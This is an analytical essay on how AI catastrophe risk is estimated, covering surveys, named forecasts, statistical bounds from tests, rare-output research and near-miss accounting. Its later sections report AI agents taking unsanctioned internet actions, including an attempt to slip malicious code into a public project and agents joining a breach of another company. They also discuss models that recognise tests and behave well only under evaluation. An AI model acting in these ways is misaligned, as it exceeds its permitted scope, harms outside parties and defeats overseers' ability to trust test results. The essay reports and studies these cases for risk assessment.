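The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. As at Trinity, survival would be weak evidence of who was right, favouring the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1. *The Extinction Tournament* makes the same point and adds that the two groups agreed on easier questions, so the gap can't be explained by one side being bad at forecasting in general.

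Participants had ample opportunity to persuade each other, and the Institute paid them for doing so, but few changed their minds, even among the most active.

The Institute then tried again with a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed strongly, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The "concerned" participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

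If C is the catastrophe and Q is a "yes" to the near-term question, a forecaster's present credence has to be an average of the two credences she might hold later:

$$P(C) = P(Q)\,P(C \mid Q) + P(\text{not } Q)\,P(C \mid \text{not } Q)$$

She cannot expect to end up higher or lower than she is now, but she can expect to move. The value of a crux is the average distance:

$$P(Q)\,\bigl|P(C \mid Q) - P(C)\bigr| + P(\text{not } Q)\,\bigl|P(C \mid \text{not } Q) - P(C)\bigr|$$

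Suppose a concerned expert and a sceptic both think there is an even chance that some AI will pass a test of dangerous ability by 2030. The concerned expert might raise their probability of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 26 if one does, and lower it to 14 if none does. The sceptic might go from 0.12 per cent to 0.20 or 0.04. Both would have taken the test seriously, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than a hundred whatever the result.

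Narayanan and Kapoor report that the follow-up traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. That makes it seem less likely that a few more years of data will close the gap. A survey's median therefore depends heavily on how many people of each outlook the organisers happened to recruit.

### How the question shapes the answer

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' median estimate was that machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The two milestones sound much the same, and Grace and her colleagues are not sure why the dates differ.

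People are also much more likely to mention extinction when asked about it. Portfolio cites a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one. This is consistent with a median of 10 per cent, since a person can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave medians of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up on question format, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

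| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No plausible amount of new evidence could have moved these people's beliefs by a factor of 600,000. Most of them presumably had no settled probability in mind and based their answers on cues in the form.

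It is less clear which change affected people's answers, because the follow-up made two at once. Respondents gave odds instead of a percentage, and they saw examples of very rare events just before answering. Asking for percentages with the same examples (0.0003 per cent for lightning) would separate the two effects, as would asking for odds with only common examples, such as rolling a five with a die.

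A list of freak events may pull answers down just as a percentage box pushes them up, so the low answers are not necessarily closer to what people believe. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will probably write 0 or 1 in a percentage box, and 1 per cent is ten thousand times too high. In *Public opinion about existential risk*, another survey that asked for percentages, 134 of 395 people answered 0 for the chance of humans being wiped out in the next 50 years, and the median answer was 1 per cent.

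The experiment tested only members of the public. Staff at the Institute were surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller for experts, who had often thought about the question before, and for superforecasters, who are used to handling probabilities. That seems likely. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter, because it would divide the experts' 3 per cent by 600, giving 1 in 20,000.

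Survey organisers sometimes misdescribe the question they asked. In 2025 the Institute asked members of a new panel what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most closely resembled a given scenario. For one scenario the average answer was 23 per cent, which the Institute's report originally presented as the scenario's probability. The two are different, because an expert could be certain that a scenario will not happen and still expect 23 per cent of her colleagues to say that it has. The Institute corrected the wording after critics objected.

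### Which catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute started that panel in June 2025, and its early surveys covered AI progress, scientific discovery and AI adoption. The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

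| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute says the risk is roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. The 10 per cent figure assumes rapid progress, and quoting it as "what experts think" omits that condition. The figure is also for the death of a tenth of humanity, so a headline saying that AI "could kill us all" wrongly presents it as the probability of extinction.

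The same panel gave much higher probabilities to a less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The superforecasters of 2022 had been much less worried than the experts about extinction, but on this question superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts did. They seem to doubt that serious harm would lead to human extinction.

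*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets the bar in between. In this study, 272 experts judged how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause catastrophic harm within five years, with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. For 18 of the 24 they gave at least 10 per cent if current trends continued. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be

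$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

or at least 85 per cent in five years. The risks surely overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, so the true total is lower. But the Institute's panel gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower threshold for deaths. The 272 experts either saw an enormous overlap or were much more pessimistic than the panel.

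A forecast can also depend on how forecasters expect people to respond to the danger. Some members of the Institute's panel thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. If a government used their low estimate as a reason not to make such rules, it would undermine one of the assumptions behind the estimate.

### Figures from named people

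Public figures rarely define the event as carefully as the panel did. Several gave estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him correctly in the article, but its summary gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years earlier.

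Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turned his remark into a statement that there is a 10 per cent chance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave no number; Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk".

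| Person | Date | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10%, "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% | human extinction from AI within the next decade |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | "meaningful risk" | catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term |
| Dario Amodei | cited in 2025 | 10–20% | loss of control, as Engels and colleagues present it |
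| Yann LeCun | cited in 2025 | negligible, no number | loss of control, as Engels and colleagues present it |

Only Hinton and Hubinger clearly mean the same event over the same period. Amodei's range looks close to theirs but has no deadline for the event, and Tegmark's 90 per cent refers to AI posing an existential threat. The average of the column would therefore not be the probability of any specific event.

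### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on any of these figures, though they have no objection to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a probability can be justified in only three ways, all of which fail here.

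One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, called a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers. For human extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

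Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare the large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would need to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. There is no accepted theory for calculating the risk from AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how governments respond to it.

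That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People trust the judgement of someone with a good record, so they ask whether a record could show who is good at estimating extinction risks. In their example, forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, but never reports a probability below 1 per cent. G could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand.

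Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F and G then differ on only one event in a hundred. With ε for G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage per forecast is about ε² on the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The luck in an average over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N). For the advantage to show through the luck,

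$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}} \ll \varepsilon^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8$$

It would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing F ahead. On the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no track record can show that a forecaster habitually overestimates rare risks.

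This is too strong, because it depends on F and G forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, they get identical scores wherever they agree, so the luck on those events cancels. About 100,000 shared events would then be enough on the logarithmic score, or a little over 1,000 if all of them had true probabilities below 1 per cent. A tournament of that size is conceivable, but it would not show that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods and bank failures is also good at forecasting AI takeovers. The lack of a reference class is therefore the more serious difficulty.

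Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe in AI's power are more likely to become AI researchers, and stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among some people in AI safety. Their argument about scoring is less convincing. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score, so they think she will report the high end of her range. But if she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or practically zero, her probability is 1 per cent, and reporting that number also gives her the best expected score.

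The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) soon accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, the standard way of working with credences. On that view, anyone who acts under uncertainty relies on some probability, stated or not, and a government that leaves AI alone acts as if the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this objection in advance. They largely agree that a unique event can have a probability, and argue only that nobody has yet given a good reason for any particular figure.

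A reader commenting on their essay asked a question that is harder to answer. If the risk is so uncertain, how can they be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it? They look only at reasons why forecasts might be too high, because they believe people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a political principle, and someone who thinks the companies building the technology should carry the burden could use the same uncertainty to argue for restrictions.

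*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends stated probabilities on more practical grounds. It argues that they let people track who predicts AI progress well, and that policymakers can use them alongside scenarios and qualitative arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

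The Institute's 2026 panel is producing such a record. Its median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's count will be a fair test of those forecasts. But forecasters can extrapolate cybercrime losses from a long series of yearly totals, and someone who predicts the next total correctly may know no more than anyone else about losing control of a superintelligence.

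## Bounding the probability from tests and incidents

A company that has built an AI model can run it many times and count how often it misbehaves, without asking any forecaster. If misbehaviour is rare, the count will often be zero. A count of zero rules out high probabilities of misbehaviour, because a model that misbehaved often would probably have done so at least once, but it doesn't show that the probability is zero. With more runs free of misbehaviour, the company can rule out lower probabilities too.

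### What a clean record shows

Suppose that each run fails with probability p and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

100 clean runs give a bound of about 3 per cent, and 1,000 give 0.3 per cent. A company would need about a million clean runs to get down to three in a million, the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton. One failure among them would raise the bound to 4.7 in a million, and the company would need almost 600,000 more clean runs to bring it back to three in a million.

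The 95 per cent confidence level is a property of the method. If the true rate is above the bound, a record this clean had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. To turn that into a credence about the rate, people have to say what they believed before the tests. Someone who began by thinking every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would end up about 95 per cent sure that the true rate was below 3/n. Bethe, who had a physical argument against ignition, could reasonably have assigned it a probability far below any bound that a feasible number of tests would give.

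A low bound per run can still allow many failures in use. If a model passes a million test runs and people then use it a billion times, the bound allows 3,000 failures.

The rule also holds only if testers notice every failure. If they would notice only half, a million clean runs count as only half a million, and the bound doubles. Repetition can also inflate the count. If a thousand runs consist of a hundred scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model always responds to a given scenario in the same way, the bound is 3 per cent, not 0.3 per cent.

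Testers can't repeat a permanent loss of control, so to bound the Compton constant they have to count a less serious event, such as an AI beating its overseer in a game. An upper bound on the probability of that event also applies to the catastrophe only if the catastrophe can't happen without it. Most runs also give the AI no opportunity to do anything terrible, so a million harmless conversations about recipes are very weak evidence about how a model would behave if it ran a company's servers.

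### Estimating failures too rare to count

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five small models trained to refuse them. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking the most likely next word, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful answer. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74 per cent got at least one harmful answer.

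Collecting 10,000 answers to everything is expensive, so they used a shortcut called importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more readily, and corrected for the difference:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here x₁ to x_k are answers from the unsafe version, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the unsafe version was 1,000 times more likely than the original to give each harmful answer, the estimate for the original is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, and their method matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But innocent rewording of a request could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for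 one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled that variation between requests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they wanted to predict from a small test how dangerous the worst request in a much larger deployment would be. They call the chance that a given request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. They found that it tends to follow a power law,

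$$-\ln Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 is above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in requests, the worst in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, the worst in 100,000 about once in 60, and the worst in a million about once in 15. A developer could see this coming from a test in which no request had succeeded.

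They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

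The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000, though many of the probabilities involved were tiny.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were much more accurate, with an average error of five percentage points, but answering a questionnaire is very different from seizing power.

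The deployments in the study were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating a thousand times further. The test and deployment requests also came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as they learn what works.

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, studied much rarer events in much smaller models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they tried to estimate how often a model would respond to random text with one particular token (a word or piece of a word). Their models were small enough to run 4.3 billion times, which gave them the true rates to check against. They chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. If the token never appeared in that many runs, the 3/n rule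 would give an upper bound of about 46 in a million, which is higher than every rate they were trying to estimate.

One group of methods searched for text that would trigger the token, then used importance sampling. Another fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail. The search methods did better, but they depend on finding a trigger. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, yet the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. The search would fail in the same way on a model that misbehaved only when given a cue that nobody could guess.

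Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search methods often estimate exactly zero for the rarest events, which is the worst possible error in a safety test. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer testing a real model would not know. Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method came closer on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. For a catastrophe, the extrapolation method is probably the better choice because it errs on the high side.

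These estimates also depend on where the inputs come from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often 12 models wrote absurdly long answers and how often 10 of them got stuck repeating themselves. The rates varied substantially with how the researchers generated the prompts, and they warn against reading their results as rates in real use.

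### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that AISI had set for seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

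Ten failures out of 122 is a rate of 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 15 per cent. If the true rate were below that range, ten or more failures would be very unlikely, and if it were above, ten or fewer would be very unlikely. AISI gives enough detail to split the count by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
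| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7%, by the 3/n rule |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The pooled 8 per cent does not describe any of these models. It would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, and lower if AISI had run the others more often.

The intervals are also too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. Some agents reused material that earlier agents had left online, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. The number of separate events is therefore debatable, as it is for the three reactors at Fukushima.

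AISI had made such behaviour more likely by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to find out the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also went beyond the intended scope in runs where they had what they needed. There is also a selection effect. AISI published this count because something had gone wrong, and the count leaves out any earlier evaluations that passed without incident. AISI is now auditing those evaluations.

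To get from this count to the probability of a catastrophe, one would need a second factor:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{unsanctioned action}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{unsanctioned action})$$

The first factor was about 0.08 in AISI's conditions. The only data on the second factor are ten runs that ended without known harm. With n = 10, the exact form of the rule gives an upper bound of 26 per cent for that factor. Nobody thinks a quarter of such incidents would end in catastrophe, but the reasons for expecting a lower figure come from outside these ten runs.

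The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened in the same month and is even easier to misread. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had joined the attack. The agents had been exchanging messages, so their decisions to join were not independent. The usual formula assumes independence, so the interval it gives, 56 to 61 per cent around a rate of 58 per cent, is not valid here. As evidence of how often evaluations lead to a break-in, this is one break-in among an unknown number of evaluations. It was still a more serious event than AISI's, because the agents got into another company's systems.

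### How reactor engineers use near misses

To learn from events like these, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed "precursors" since 1979, on the advice of Lewis's review group. In a precursor, part of a reactor's protection failed but the core survived. In September 1977, for example, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators dealt with it in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of fault began the accident at Three Mile Island.

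For each precursor, analysts take the plant's event tree, mark the parts that failed as failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining protection would have failed too. The commission counts an event as a precursor if this chance was at least about one in a million. Adding up the chances over T reactor-years gives a rough accident rate:

$$\text{accident rate} \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_i P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{precursor}_i)$$

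Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years produce 40 precursors that each had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming an accident, and one that had a one in 100 chance. The expected number of accidents is 0.014, or 14 per million reactor-years. The one severe precursor contributes more than two-thirds of that, so a count of 41 precursors would be almost useless without their severities.

Applying this to AI would take several things that do not yet exist. They include an equivalent of reactor-years, such as the number of hours agents have worked with internet access, and a requirement that everyone report near misses using the same definition. At present, the public hears mainly about the near misses that companies and institutes choose to disclose.

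The chance that each precursor would have led to catastrophe is the hardest quantity to estimate. Engineers can calculate it for a reactor from an event tree, but there is no comparable tree linking a rejected piece of malicious code to a permanent loss of control. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, but nobody has measured how often such vigilance fails.

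AI models also change much faster than reactors, so a record of near misses can be out of date within months. Such a record could still be useful if AISI repeated the same test on each new model, because it would show changes in the rate of unsanctioned actions, even if nobody could say what fraction of those actions would end in disaster.

### Models that recognise a test

If an AI model can tell tests from real use, it can behave well in the tests and fail afterwards. The physicists who calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere never faced this problem, because nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

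In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked about each one in several ways. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

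Part of that ability may be sensitivity to style. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings of real transcripts depended on which AI had written the transcript, and they partly corrected for this. They also asked the models directly, which is different from a model raising the question unprompted during a task. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied internally distinguished test prompts from real ones.

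Some models mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so these percentages are a lower limit on how often models recognise tests.

The effect on the bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a model recognises a share w of its tests and always behaves well in them, and that in the rest it fails with probability p, as it would in real use. Each test run then fails with probability (1 − w)p, and n clean runs give

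$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{(1-w)\,n}$$

If the model recognises 80 per cent of its tests, only 200,000 of a million clean runs count towards the bound, which rises from 3 to 15 in a million. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound, however many runs the testers add.

A score of 0.89 cannot simply replace w. A model could avoid detection by misbehaving only in the few situations that looked least like a test. It would still pass every test even if it could not tell whether nearly all other situations were tests, so the imperfect scores in *EvalDetectBench* offer little reassurance.

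It is less clear whether today's models act on what they recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews three earlier experiments. In one, changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. The third found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation. Declining seems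 better than publishing a bound that might mean nothing.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences. This could have happened in AISI's runs, since AISI can't yet say when its agents understood they were dealing with real people, and its evidence so far is mixed. The 8 per cent could therefore be too high or too low, even for the conditions in which AISI measured it.

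One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study from OpenAI, describes removing identifying details from past user conversations and having a new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations and four models, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before seeing any data from real users. When the rate of a misbehaviour then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they had predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time. The models also showed signs of treating the conversation as a test about as often in the simulations as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

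This removes much of the bias for ordinary chat, but it does less for the failures that matter most here. If all 1.3 million conversations had involved one model and no reply had contained a failure, the bound would be 2.3 in a million, just below Buck's figure. Agents that use tools are the hardest case, because the researchers may have to reconstruct the outside systems the agent was changing. Replayed conversations contain only situations that people have already put to earlier, weaker models.

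## Allowing for error and combining estimates

A bound of 2.3 in a million from replayed conversations holds only if the replays resemble real use closely enough. The chance that they don't is surely much larger than 2.3 in a million, so anyone who quotes the bound as the risk leaves out most of the risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about very small probabilities of disaster in general. When an expert calculates one, the result is the probability of disaster assuming the argument behind the calculation is sound.

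Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

and the expert has supplied only P(X | A). Take the three in a million attached to Compton's name, and suppose that someone really had calculated it. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would leave a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the total is

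$$0.999 \times (3 \times 10^{-6}) + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

or 13 in a million, of which 10 come from the possible flaw. A physicist who refined the calculation until it gave three in a billion would only bring the total down from 13 to 10. Even Bethe's "simply impossible", which sets P(X | A) to zero, would leave it at 10.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, had a similar worry in March 1946, before an underwater bomb test. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he warned Bethe that even the best human intellect lacks the imagination to foresee what happens far into new territory.

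The total depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. The table shows the total in chances per million, for a claimed risk of three in a million.

| Chance of a flaw | 0.1% chance of disaster if flawed | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 13 | 103 |
| 1 in 100 | 13 | 103 | 1,003 |

### How often careful arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues based their estimate of the flaw rate on retractions of scientific papers. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. One statistical study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. infoDOCKET's *Why retractions data could be a powerful tool for cleaning up science* (2025) puts the share of 2022 articles since retracted at about 0.2 per cent, which is within that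 range.

Retractions are a poor measure of honest error, however. Ord and colleagues cited a study that blamed unintentional errors for 62 per cent of them. *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals* reports a later count of 2,047 retracted papers, in which errors accounted for 21 per cent and misconduct for 67 per cent. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* lists several other studies that put misconduct at 64 to 76 per cent. If a fifth of the 0.2 per cent are honest mistakes, the rate is about one in 2,500. But an argument can be badly flawed without anyone retracting it, so the rate of serious flaws is presumably higher.

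Small slips are far more common. Hospital staff get 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained an error, mostly in rounding or copying. Most of these errors probably changed nothing important. One in 1,000 is a reasonable figure to try in the formula, but we can't tell from these data whether it is right for a safety argument.

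Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the flaw rate in parts:

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Here T means that the background theory is good enough for the purpose, M means that the model built from it is also good enough, and C means that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a flaw in the theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program gave results in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

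Their main example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The designers expected about 6 megatons and no more than 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the bomb yielded 15. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and reached islanders, servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

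Ord and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that the designers neglected lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel, and that it supplied most of the energy. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this is false. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behaved under pressure, but think the real reason may never be fully understood.

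Bravo is still good evidence that experts can be badly wrong about a test with high stakes, and it is more worrying if nobody can say why they were wrong. We can't estimate a flaw rate from it, because people remember it for having gone wrong. The yield was about 2.5 times the prediction. That is a bigger error than the margin of 1.6 in the atmospheric ignition report, but the report used deliberately exaggerated values, while the Bravo prediction was a best guess.

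### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

The fullest later attempts to put a number on this kind of risk concern particle colliders. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), newspapers asked whether it might destroy the planet. Brookhaven had four physicists look into it. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three dangers. The collider might make a black hole. It might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or it might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself.

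They argued that known physics rules out all three, and then checked this against cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been making similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ of these collisions have happened where their effects would have reached us by now, and RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would destroy empty space.

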